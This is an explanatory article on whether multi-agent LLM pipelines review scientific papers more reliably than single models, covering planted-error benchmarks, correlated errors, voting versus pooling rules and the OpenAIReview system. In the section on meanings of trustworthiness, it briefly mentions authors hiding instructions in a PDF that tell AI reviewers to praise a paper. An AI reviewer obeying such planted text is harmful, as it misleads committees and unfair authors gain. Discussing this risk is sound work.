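# Multi-agent review pipelines for scientific papers: can assembled LLM reviewers be more trustworthy than any single model?

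## What a multi-agent review pipeline is and what it would mean to trust one

A multi-agent review pipeline is a software system in which several language-model agents follow a fixed workflow to read a scientific paper, check one another's findings and merge them into one review. Each agent is a large language model (LLM) with a role and instructions, and often with access to outside software. People build such systems because a single LLM prompted to read a paper and comment on it misses many errors and reports some that are not there. Whether a group of models does better than its best member depends a good deal on the task.

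### Peer review and the shortage of reviewers

In peer review, independent experts judge a manuscript before a journal or conference publishes it. At a typical AI conference, the organisers send each paper to a few reviewers, who write comments and give a score. The authors respond in a rebuttal, and the reviewers then discuss the paper and may change their scores. A senior committee member summarises the reports in a meta-review, and an area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, recommends acceptance or rejection. At a journal, an editor does both of these jobs. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set out a two-round version in its reviewer instructions for its 2026 conference. Two human reviewers had from 12 August to 1 September 2025 to write the first reports, and only papers that passed that round went on to further reviewers and a rebuttal.

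According to AAAI (2026), the conference's main track received nearly 29,000 papers. After the organisers removed those that broke the submission rules, about 23,000 went to review, nearly twice as many as the year before. The programme committee almost tripled, to more than 28,000 people. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, notes that early-career researchers do much of this work and that hardly anyone is paid for it.

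Human reviewers also miss most errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of research by AI agents, cites a trial in which 522 reviewers found on average 2.6 of nine major errors. AI reviews are cheap by comparison. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) that AAAI added one clearly labelled AI review to every paper that reached full review, for less than a dollar each.

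### One paper's way through a pipeline

Suppose a team submits a paper on forecasting hospital admissions, and it has four faults. One equation has a plus sign where there should be a minus. The abstract gives an accuracy of 87%, but the results table gives 78%. The introduction credits an earlier study with a finding that the study contradicts. The team never mentions that it dropped some hospitals from the data.

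The first step is text extraction, in which software converts the PDF into text that a model can read, with equations and tables in a structured form. This step doesn't judge the paper, but if it drops a minus sign, a reviewer model can later confidently report an algebra error that isn't in the original. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) explains that its system passed both the original file and the converted text to the later stages.

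Then separate reviewers read the paper. In a panel, several LLM reviewers do the same job without seeing one another's reports, so that one may notice the 87% if another misses it. The panel loses this benefit to the extent that different models make the same mistakes on the same papers, which researchers call correlated errors. A designer can also divide the job among the reviewers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) presents Skepthical, a pipeline with one module each for citations, mathematics and numbers, and a fourth for general issues. The AAAI system also divided the work (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness, significance), but it ran the stages in sequence and each stage saw the earlier results, so it was not strictly a panel.

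Some pipelines add a discussion, or debate, in which agents read one another's arguments and may revise their own. If one reviewer criticizes the hospital paper for testing no rival forecasting method, another can point to the page where it does.

An audit check tests a review comment against the evidence, then keeps, corrects or drops it. It is meant to remove false positives, which are comments that report a problem the paper does not have. Biswas and colleagues built a version for the whole draft review, in which a self-critique stage checked for unsupported claims and conflicts with the paper, and a final stage revised the review.

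When reading alone does not settle a point, an agent at any stage may make a tool call, which is a request to outside software. Skepthical can pass the suspect equation to a computer algebra program and check the percentages by running code. For the misreported study, it gives a model both the claim and the cited paper. Tools provide evidence that does not depend on a model's memory. They are unlikely to help with the missing hospitals, because nothing on the page is wrong.

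A meta-reviewer, which may be an agent or a person, then merges the comments into one report, removing duplicates and deciding what to include. Good findings can be lost at this step. When Biswas and colleagues inserted flaws in how papers presented their significance, the stage that checks significance caught 53% of them, but the final review mentioned only 45%.

The last stage is the human decision. AAAI (2025) ruled out automated decisions and numerical ratings when it announced its system, so committee members still had to weigh the AI review against the human ones. A pipeline with this role can do harm only by influencing what people believe, which is one reason false positives matter so much.

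### History: the systems of 2024

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, sort agent systems into those that divide the work to get better reviews and those that simulate the review process to study it. Both kinds go back to 2024 and were first built on models that are now far out of date. In *MARG* (D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues, 2024), a leader agent questioned worker agents that each held a piece of the paper, because the version of GPT-4 used could take in only about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) at once. Expert agents concentrated on experiments, clarity or impact, and a fresh group of agents then refined or deleted each comment. Users rated 3.7 comments per paper as good, compared with 1.7 for the best simpler method. Dividing the work did not produce this gain alone, since a plain multi-agent version matched fewer of the human reviewers' comments than a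 single agent with nearly the same prompt (8.5% compared with 10.6%).

*AgentReview* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) simulated reviewers, authors and area chairs to study peer review itself. In its basic setting, the spread of the reviewers' ratings shrank by 27.2% after discussion, so the reviewers converged, but their ratings did not necessarily become more accurate. The third system, from *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), was built to grade machine-learning papers that a program wrote on its own. It had GPT-4o write five reviews of each paper and then combine them in the role of an area chair. On 500 papers from the ICLR 2022 conference, it reached the right decision 65% of the time, with accepted and rejected papers weighted equally. Human reviewers reached 66% in an experiment at a different conference.

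### Five meanings of "more trustworthy"

Someone who calls a pipeline more trustworthy than a single model could mean any of these:

- It finds more of the real errors.
- It raises fewer false ones. When Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, put a review tool online for anyone to use, most complaints concerned false positives and minor nitpicks.
- It scores papers more accurately, or at least ranks strong ones above weak ones. Single models can fail badly here. Verma had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 conference; four of them accepted nearly every paper, though the conference had taken fewer than a quarter.
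- It gives the same answer twice. Lu and colleagues found that combining five reviews could reduce the variation in the result but did little for its accuracy. A model that accepts everything is, after all, perfectly consistent.
- It resists manipulation, for example by an author who hides an instruction in the PDF telling any AI reviewer to praise the paper. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, found that automated reviewers remain vulnerable to manipulation through the submission.

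A system can improve on one of these and get worse on another. For example, a hypothetical paper might have ten errors, with each correct comment identifying a different one.

| Arrangement | Comments | Real errors found | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 8 | 6 | 60% | 75% |
| Three models, every distinct comment kept | 20 | 8 | 80% | 40% |
| The same three, after an audit check | 11 | 7 | 70% | 64% |

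The detection rate, or recall, is the share of known errors that a reviewer finds. Precision is the share of its comments that point to real problems. Pooling, which keeps every distinct problem that any panel member reports, finds two more errors here than the single model but adds ten false comments. The audit check then removes eight of the twelve false comments, but also wrongly removes one good comment. An author with a free afternoon before the deadline might want all twenty pooled comments, while an area chair with many papers to handle might reasonably prefer the single model.

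Real systems can also perform almost equally at ranking papers but very differently at finding errors. Nguyen and colleagues took pairs of papers, one stronger and one weaker by signs such as citations and acceptance decisions, and checked whether the weaker paper drew more comments. It did 80% of the time with a single prompt to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a small, cheap model, and 83% of the time with the best pipeline, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5. When the researchers put known errors into papers, the single prompt caught 31.0% of them and the pipeline caught 71.6%.

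### Planted errors and other yardsticks

Nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real paper, so researchers measure a reviewer's detection rate with a planted-error test. They insert known mistakes into real papers, run the reviewer on the altered versions, and count how many of those mistakes it reports. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. A subtle error might be a flipped sign in a minor term of an equation, and a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. Three models from different companies then judged whether each review had identified each error.

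Zubeldia and colleagues also ran every reviewer on an unaltered copy of each paper to measure false alarms. Real papers have faults of their own, so a complaint about an unaltered copy may be right. They therefore checked those complaints too, some with panels of models and some with code or algebra. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%.

Without that second half, a high detection rate is hard to interpret. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71. GPT-5.5 wrote 512 comments in total, and Litvak did not check how many of the rest were right. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions that Litvak had created by deleting passages, much like the missing hospitals in the example above.

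Precision also depends on how common errors are. Imagine a checker that catches 90% of wrong statements and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. If half of all statements are wrong, 90% of its alarms are real. If only 1% are wrong, the checker raises 9 real alarms and 99 false ones per thousand statements, so its precision is about 8%. The same effect appears in the rates measured by *MedPhysBench* (2026), which tested twelve models on medical-physics calculations rather than papers. Half of its items contain a planted error. Five recent models caught at least 96.7% of these with at most 4% false alarms, but for the other seven, at most 9% of alarms would be real if only 1% of calculations were wrong.

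Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Teo and colleagues inserted contradictions into conference papers, and their system caught more than 70% of those that affected a paper's main claims. In papers withdrawn because of real errors, it found 26% of the errors by a lenient matching standard and 16% by a strict one. The withdrawn papers came mostly from theoretical mathematics and physics, fields for which the system was not designed, so the gap somewhat overstates the difference. It is still large enough that planted-error scores are better for comparing systems than for predicting how many mistakes a system will find in new submissions.

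An older measure is agreement with human reviewers, either how many of their comments a system reproduces or how closely its scores follow theirs. But human reviewers agree little with each other. D'Arcy and colleagues found that one human reviewer's report matched only about 9% of the comments in another's. Lu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 between two human scores for the same paper, and 0.18 between their program's score and the human average. The second comparison favors the program because an average is less noisy than one person's score. A comment that no human made may also be either a false alarm or the most valuable one in the review, and measuring agreement does not show which.

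### The best single model as the standard

A pipeline can look impressive when compared with a weak model. In the astrophysics half of their test, Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence request for a referee report. GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the planted errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public system whose inner workings are undocumented, found 40.7%, which is more than three times Gemini's result but about 20 points below GPT-5.5's. The comparison to look for in any study is therefore between the pipeline and the best single model, with both given the same access to the paper.

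The underlying model can also account for part of a pipeline's apparent success. Teo and colleagues ran their system on Claude, while its rivals used OpenAI models. When they moved one rival to the same Claude model, it improved considerably, most of all on the most serious contradictions. Their system still did much better than that rival, which is much stronger evidence for its design than the original comparison.

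Comparisons should also account for cost, since a pipeline may call models dozens of times while a single reviewer calls one once. In Litvak's test, the commercial tool Refine.ink cost about $50 a paper and caught 57 errors, while GPT-5.5 caught 71 for 30 cents. Refine.ink did catch errors that the others missed, so it could still be useful in a group. The fairest test of an expensive pipeline would compare it with a single model given the same budget for longer reasoning or repeated readings, but few studies match costs this closely. Repeated readings may not help either. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on the same papers, and the extra runs found no additional errors.

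## When combining reviewers helps, and how correlated errors limit it

A group of reviewers can outperform its members only if they make different mistakes. Copies of one model mostly make the same mistakes, which would explain why Litvak's repeated runs added nothing. The gain also depends on how accurate each reviewer is and on the rule for merging their reports.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classical argument for groups is a theorem about majority votes that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and an odd number of voters each have the same probability of picking the correct one. Suppose also that they vote independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. If each voter's probability of being correct is above one half, the majority vote of three or more people is right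 more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

Take five independent reviewers who must each decide whether the plus sign in the hospital paper's equation is an error, and who are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are right:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942

Five reviewers at 80% therefore make one panel at about 94%.

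If each reviewer is right less than half the time, the theorem implies that adding reviewers makes the majority less accurate. When each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 25 only about 15%. This case matters for paper review because many errors are hard to see. If each of the five has a 20% chance of noticing that the hospital paper dropped some hospitals, a majority will notice about 6% of the time, so voting will usually hide a problem that one reviewer might well have raised.

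The theorem also assumes that the voters are equally good. Suppose one reviewer is right 90% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and all three err independently. Their majority is right 79% of the time, which is better than either weak reviewer but much worse than the strong one. So a panel can do worse than its best single model even when the models' errors are independent.

### Three rules for merging error reports

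A review is a list of comments, so a pipeline that combines reviews needs a rule for which comments to keep. If three independent reviewers each have a 60% chance of finding any given error, the chance that all three miss it is 6.4% (0.4³). Keeping every comment therefore catches 93.6% of errors. Keeping only comments made by at least two reviewers catches 64.8% (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³), and keeping only those made by all three catches 21.6% (0.6³).

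False positives change in the same direction. Suppose a paper has 10 errors and 100 sound passages, and each reviewer also has a 10% chance, again independently, of wrongly criticizing any given sound passage.

| Rule | Real errors reported | Sound passages criticized | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 60% | 10% | 38% |
| Any one reports it | 93.6% | 27.1% | 26% |
| At least two report it | 64.8% | 2.8% | 70% |
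| All three report it | 21.6% | 0.1% | 96% |

The "any one" rule, which pools all the reviewers' comments, suits an author who has time to check every comment. It also suits a pipeline with a good audit later on, because an audit can remove false comments but cannot recover an error that the merging step dropped. The "all three" rule makes sense only when a false accusation would do real damage, such as a claim that data were invented.

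The "at least two" rule looks like the best choice for an area chair because it beats the single reviewer in every column, but it does so only because each reviewer finds more than half of the errors. If three independent reviewers each found 31%, the rate Nguyen and colleagues measured for a single prompt to a small model, the rule would find only 23%.

These figures all assume that the reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose instead that half of the errors in a paper are conspicuous, so that each reviewer finds them 90% of the time, and half are subtle, so that each finds them 30% of the time. Each reviewer still finds 60% overall, but the "any one" rule now catches 82.8% instead of 93.6%, "at least two" catches 59.4%, and "all three" catches 37.8%. The results of the three rules are closer together, and requiring two reports no longer catches more errors than a single reviewer would.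 If the reviewers were identical, every rule would catch exactly 60%. Correlation affects false alarms in the same way. When a sound passage looks wrong to every reviewer, requiring a second report does little to protect the author.

A second LLM can add very little in practice. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on screening, which is deciding which papers belong in a literature review. A system of two LLMs found 99% of the relevant papers, while the best single model found 98%. Only 27% of the papers the pair selected were relevant.

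### The effective number of reviewers

A formula converts the overlap between reviewers' errors into an equivalent number of independent reviewers. Each reviewer has a column with a 1 for every item it gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right. The correlation between two reviewers' columns is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. The average correlation over all pairs of reviewers is called r.

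The derivation starts from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average bounces around by chance. Suppose n reviewers each have errors with variance s². The variance of their average has n terms for the individual reviewers and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs:

(1/n²) × [n s² + n(n − 1) r s²] = (s²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

If the reviewers were fully independent, m of them would have an average with variance s²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of reviewers:

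m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With nine reviewers and an r of 0.44, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52, or about 2. Adding more reviewers of the same kind hardly helps, because the result approaches 1/r as n grows, and 1/r here is about 2.3. In the example with conspicuous and subtle errors, r is 0.375, so the three reviewers count as about 1.7.

The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it for samples whose members resemble one another. It describes an average, so it applies most naturally to scores and votes, and even there it doesn't account for bias. If every model rates papers a point too high, the average of a hundred models will also be a point too high. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives an extreme example from rough numerical estimation. In one comparison, averaging 15 models would have shrunk their biases almost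 fourfold if the biases had been independent, but it didn't shrink them at all (a factor of 1.00).

The formula can mislead for pooling, because a pooled review misses an error only when every reviewer misses it, and pairwise correlations do not determine how often that happens. For example, three reviewers might each miss half the errors, with r equal to 0 for every pair. If they are fully independent, all three miss one error in eight. If the third reviewer instead misses an error exactly when only one of the first two misses it, r is still 0 for every pair, but no error is missed by all three. If the third misses an error exactly when the first two both miss it or both catch it, r is again 0 for every pair, but all three miss a quarter of the errors.

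*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures how much it matters. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. A few faulty answer keys could explain part of the gap, but it appeared again on harder mathematics problems and on programming tasks. Estimates based on pairwise correlations will therefore probably understate how often all the models in a large panel fail together.

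### How strongly language models' errors correlate

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey, covering more than 350 models. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will agree on most of the questions they get right. On Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 exam questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated.

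Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did models with the same architecture. Larger and more accurate models had more correlated errors too, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. On Helm, agreement was about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy, and 2.2 points higher when the models came from the same company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the company mattered more (6.6 points, compared with about 1.4 for accuracy). A designer who fills a panel with the strongest available models is therefore likely to choose models that tend to make the same mistakes.

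This overlap can spoil checking as well as voting. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, the grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It overrated models weaker than itself, especially related ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used such correlations to calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. Two further sets of 1,000 items gave 2.35 and 2.48. The first five judges were worth 90% as many independent judges as all nine.

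The panel also did badly against its best member:

| Item set | Nine-judge majority | Best single judge | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.48 |

On MNLI, a vote among nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been about 94% accurate. But all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Standard methods that give more weight to better judges closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and independent voting, even when Kohli let them use the correct answers.

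A larger and newer panel provided essentially no more independent votes than Kohli's panel of nine, which included older models such as GPT-4o. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models from ten providers, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on the same three kinds of task. By the same formula, the 32 judges were equivalent to between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes.

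The count depends on the panel's purpose, though. Li and colleagues also measured how closely the 32 judges' votes matched the spread of human opinion on each item, which matters when people reasonably disagree. On that measure, the panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. Another measure, based on how varied the judges' departures from human opinion were, gave 4.2 to 6.5. A large panel might therefore be slightly more useful to a conference that wants its reviewers to reflect a real division of opinion than to a conference that wants a correct verdict, but it would still be worth far fewer than 32 opinions.

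Which judges were on a panel mattered more than how many there were. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with models that ranked 15th or lower. This raised the variety measure by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose and tested the new panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones. Rewording is a less effective way to reduce shared errors. When they reordered the answer options, the judges changed some answers, but in most comparisons their errors remained more alike than they would have been if the judges' answers had changed independently.

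These experiments used short questions with fixed answers, not paper reviews, which may make shared failure look rarer than it is in open-ended work. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. At least one model got each question right with options, but every model failed the same ten questions without them. A model can pick the right option by luck, but it is unlikely to write a correct referee comment that way.

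### Why votes lose to the best member and pooling need not

*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Donghwan Kim, 2026) compared majority voting with the best single model for every possible trio in three pools of 20 to 30 models. The majority beat the best member in 9.95% of trios on a general knowledge test, 4.68% on a test of common misconceptions, and 0.61% on questions that required combining facts from several documents. Picking the best member with hindsight slightly favors the single model. When Kim instead picked it using half of the items and made the comparison on the other half, the shares rose to 16%, 13% and 3%.

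Groups that contain only strong models do somewhat better. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of models on bioengineering questions, the best model answered 90.0% of 359 multiple-choice items correctly. A vote among the top three models also scored 90.0%, and a vote among the top five or seven scored 91.1%, about four more questions. Chen found that a mixed group of similarly accurate models beat repeated samples from the single best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points on one benchmark. These gains are small given that a group costs several times as much to run as a single model.

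Yet in every one of Donghwan Kim's trios, another member was right on an item that the best member got wrong. Voting made poor use of this knowledge, since the two weaker models outvoted a correct best member about three to four times as often as they corrected a mistaken one.

Combining reviewers works differently for scoring a paper than for finding its errors. A panel that votes on acceptance must settle on one answer, and the vote gives no way to tell which member to believe. When the panel is looking for errors, it can keep a correct comment that only one reviewer made and leave an audit check or an author to test it. In Litvak's test, for example, only pooling the reviewers' error reports would have kept the errors that Refine.ink alone caught. The poor record of majority votes is therefore strong evidence against voting on verdicts, but weak evidence against pooling error reports.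 Pooling still cannot recover an error that every reviewer missed, and it collects all the reviewers' false alarms.

### The objection from hard items

Models can make correlated errors without thinking alike. In the example with conspicuous and subtle errors, r was 0.375 only because some errors were harder to find, even though no reviewer copied another and no two had the same training. A critic could argue that the studies above measure little more than differences in how hard the questions are.

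Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make the strongest case for this view in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Garg also co-wrote the 2025 survey that found the correlations. The three fitted a model from educational testing to the same kind of leaderboard data, with a difficulty for each item and an ability for each LLM. Once the model accounted for item difficulty, the remaining correlation between LLMs was much smaller, and for some pairs it was slightly negative.

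Their second experiment weakens that conclusion. The difficulty estimates came from the LLMs' own answers, so an item counted as hard if most models got it wrong. When the researchers fitted the statistical model to OpenAI's systems alone, those systems appeared almost uncorrelated, because the questions they tended to miss together were counted as hard. The correlation reappeared when the researchers added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. Their analysis also assigned a difficulty to each answer option. If most models choose the same wrong option, that option is counted as "hard to reject", which is hardly different from saying that the models share a misconception.

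A better test measures difficulty independently of the models. Kohli used disagreement among the 100 human labellers. This measure explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges on MNLI, or 13.5% with a finer division of the items. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which preserves only the correlation due to difficulty. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty measured this way left most of the correlation unexplained. Human disagreement is an imperfect measure, since an item can be hard for everyone without dividing people. The human labellers faced the same hard items, yet their effective number by the same method was between 4.0 and 5.8, roughly twice the models'.

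In the estimation study, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, different models tended to guess too high or too low together, whereas difficulty alone should make guesses scatter. Their errors still correlated at 0.69 after the researchers removed the part that depended on the size of the quantity, and mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause of the correlation.

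Donghwan Kim's audit examines whether measures of overlap only reflect how good the models are. One common measure, the share of items that two models do not both get right, tracked low accuracy almost perfectly (correlations of 0.97 to 0.99), so a designer who maximized this kind of "diversity" would mostly be choosing weak models.

Shared failure held up better. For three voters there is an exact relation:

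gain over the best member = 1 − B − 3D + 2F

B is the best member's accuracy, D is the average share of items that a pair both get wrong, and F is the share that all three get wrong. The last two terms count the majority's mistakes. An item that exactly two members miss adds one to the count in 3D. An item that all three miss adds three, but the majority has made only one mistake, so the 2F term removes the extra two. Among trios with similar best and average accuracy, those with more shared failures gained less from voting. This association was moderate on two benchmarks (−0.40 and −0.52) and weak and uncertain on the third (−0.18). It shrank further when Kim adjusted for all three members' accuracies, and the formula makes a negative sign likely anyway. The audit did not adjust for item difficulty, so it cannot settle the main objection.

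The objection makes little difference when predicting how well a panel will do. If all three reviewers miss subtle errors, a fourth of the same kind will probably miss them too, whether because the errors are hard to spot or because the models were trained alike. The cause matters when choosing a remedy. A model with different training might catch an error that the others miss because of a shared misconception. If no reader could catch the error from the paper alone, the review needs other evidence, such as the original data or a run of the code.

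### Three providers and shared hallucinations

Builders of review pipelines often try to reduce correlated errors by using models from different companies. In *Preprints.ai*, Hahnel describes a pipeline that assigns nine reviewing agents to models from three providers "to ensure genuine inter-model independence". Hahnel writes that when three model families agree on a finding, the probability of a shared hallucination is substantially lower than a single model's error rate, but acknowledges that the system still needs systematic validation.

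Three models cannot all be wrong together more often than any one of them is wrong, so the claim must be true in its weakest form. How much less often they are all wrong depends on how correlated their errors are. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in one of every thousand cases. With a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's panel, a second model is wrong in 45% of the cases where the first is.

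*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) is the closest direct test. It compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, the same three model families that Hahnel's pipeline uses, on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, which would make the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation probably overstates how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Still, using models from different providers clearly did not make their errors independent.

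Adding a different type of model may not make the reviewers' errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary LLM judges with a separate kind of automated judge, two decision models from different vendors. The LLMs repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

The strongest evidence that combining models helps comes from references. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for scholarly references and looked up the results in three databases. Titles given by only one model matched a real publication 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles given by two models and 95.6% for those given by three or more. Two models seldom invent the same title because there are so many possible ones, but both may remember a famous paper. Agreement is therefore good evidence that a work exists, though it doesn't show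 whether the work supports the claim it is cited for.

Different models often invent the same false name when there is an obvious mistake to make. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, had six models write Rust programs and checked whether the software packages in the code existed. Some of the false names belonged to real components of the Rust language that the models had mistaken for separate packages. Of the distinct names of this kind, 55% came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other false names.

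Some false comments on a paper are more likely than others to be shared by several models. Three models are unlikely to invent the same nonexistent study, but they may well all misread an unusual notation, or object to a method that textbooks discourage but the paper has good reason to use. Agreement on such points deserves less confidence than it usually gets. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right in more than 99.9% of such cases. Huotala and colleagues found that models screening papers agreed closely with one another (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but matched the human decisions only weakly (a correlation of 0.37). The two statistics are not directly comparable, but a pipeline that uses agreement among its agents to measure confidence, as Hahnel's does, could give a high confidence score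 to a wrong answer.

Agents from different companies may also share their input, so a minus sign lost in text extraction can mislead all of them at once.

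## Choosing independent reviewers and pooling the errors they find

Pooling helps much only if the reviewers miss different errors. The simplest approach is to run one model several times. A designer can also use models from different companies, give each agent a different role, or have each agent read a different part of the paper.

### What each kind of variety can remove

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may flag the wrong sign in the hospital paper's equation on one reading and miss it on the next. Repeated runs can catch errors missed by chance, though each extra run takes as much compute as the first. They don't help when the model misunderstands a method, because it will probably do so every time.

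A model from another company might understand the method, but it may cost much more or much less. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six models wrote 23,652 reviews for an average of 5.8 cents each at October 2026 list prices. A review from Google's Flash cost just over 1 cent, and one from Anthropic's Sonnet cost about 29 cents.

A role changes what a model attends to. An agent told to check only numbers is more likely to compare the 87% in the hospital paper's abstract with the 78% in its table. But if all the agents run on one model, they share its gaps in knowledge. Each specialist usually reads the whole paper, so running five specialists takes about as much compute as five runs without roles.

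Dividing the paper among agents makes each one read its part closely, which can catch errors that a model skims over in a long document. It can also hide errors, because an agent that sees only the abstract cannot know that the table gives a different figure. The designer therefore has to add extra calls that pass information between the parts.

Reviews by models from different companies raise different criticisms. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models review the same 24 submissions to ICLR 2027. Doubts about novelty appeared in 46% to 83% of reviews by Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards, but in at most 21% of those by GPT and Gemini models. Criticisms of mathematical or technical mistakes were most common from Gemini 4 models (33% to 62% of reviews), less common from GPT models (8% to 29%) and absent from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8. These percentages are rough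 because there were so few papers, and the criticisms may be wrong. Still, a panel of Claude Opus 4.8 alone would probably report few mathematical errors however many times it ran.

### OpenAIReview: one model, one passage at a time

Nguyen and colleagues provide the best evidence on reading a paper in pieces. They mainly studied OpenAIReview, an open-source system from a University of Chicago lab. Despite its name, it can run on models from several companies.

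The system splits a paper into passages of roughly equal length and reviews them in order. For each one, the model receives the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the notation, definitions, key equations, assumptions and claims so far. It checks for a fixed list of problems, such as errors in formulas, inconsistent notation, overstated claims and methods too vague to reproduce. It is also instructed to look for an answer in the surrounding text before raising a concern. A separate call then adds anything new to the summary. After the last passage, a final step merges comments about the same problem.

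A paper with twenty passages therefore needs about forty calls. In the hospital paper, the summary could keep the 87% from the abstract until the model reached the table with 78%. But the same model makes every call, so there is still only one reviewer.

Nguyen and colleagues' planted-error test used 74 papers from eight fields: computational complexity, machine learning, econometrics, experimental high-energy physics, mathematics, atomic physics, genomics and applied statistics. They ran the two most expensive models on only 24 papers, three per field, and the main results come from that subset. One language model wrote the errors, and another rejected any that looked like typos or were not really wrong. The errors included small edits to equations, false claims, faulty reasoning, and flaws in study design or analysis.

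A reviewer got credit only if its comment quoted the altered text and a judge model agreed that the explanation identified the planted error. The table gives the share of errors found with each model and with coarse, an open-source multi-agent system.

| Model | Single prompt | 'coarse | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | not run | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | not run | 68.1% |
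| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0% | 20.7% | 55.8% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 31.4% | 12.8% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 18.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 14.7% | 12.3% | 33.0% |

With every model, OpenAIReview found more errors than a single prompt did. The gain was largest for DeepSeek (24.8 points) and smallest for GPT-5.5 (11.8 points). But GPT-5.5 with a single prompt still found more errors than any of the four cheaper models did with the full system. A designer with a limited budget might therefore do better by paying for a stronger model than by building a more complex pipeline.

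With GPT-5.5, the system raised detection of experimental flaws from 67.0% to 85.2% and of false claims from 67.0% to 83.3%. Detection of altered equations hardly changed (45.8% to 47.3%). The running summary probably explains the difference, because it helps when the evidence against a statement is several pages away. A reader who spots a flipped sign usually does so from the equation itself.

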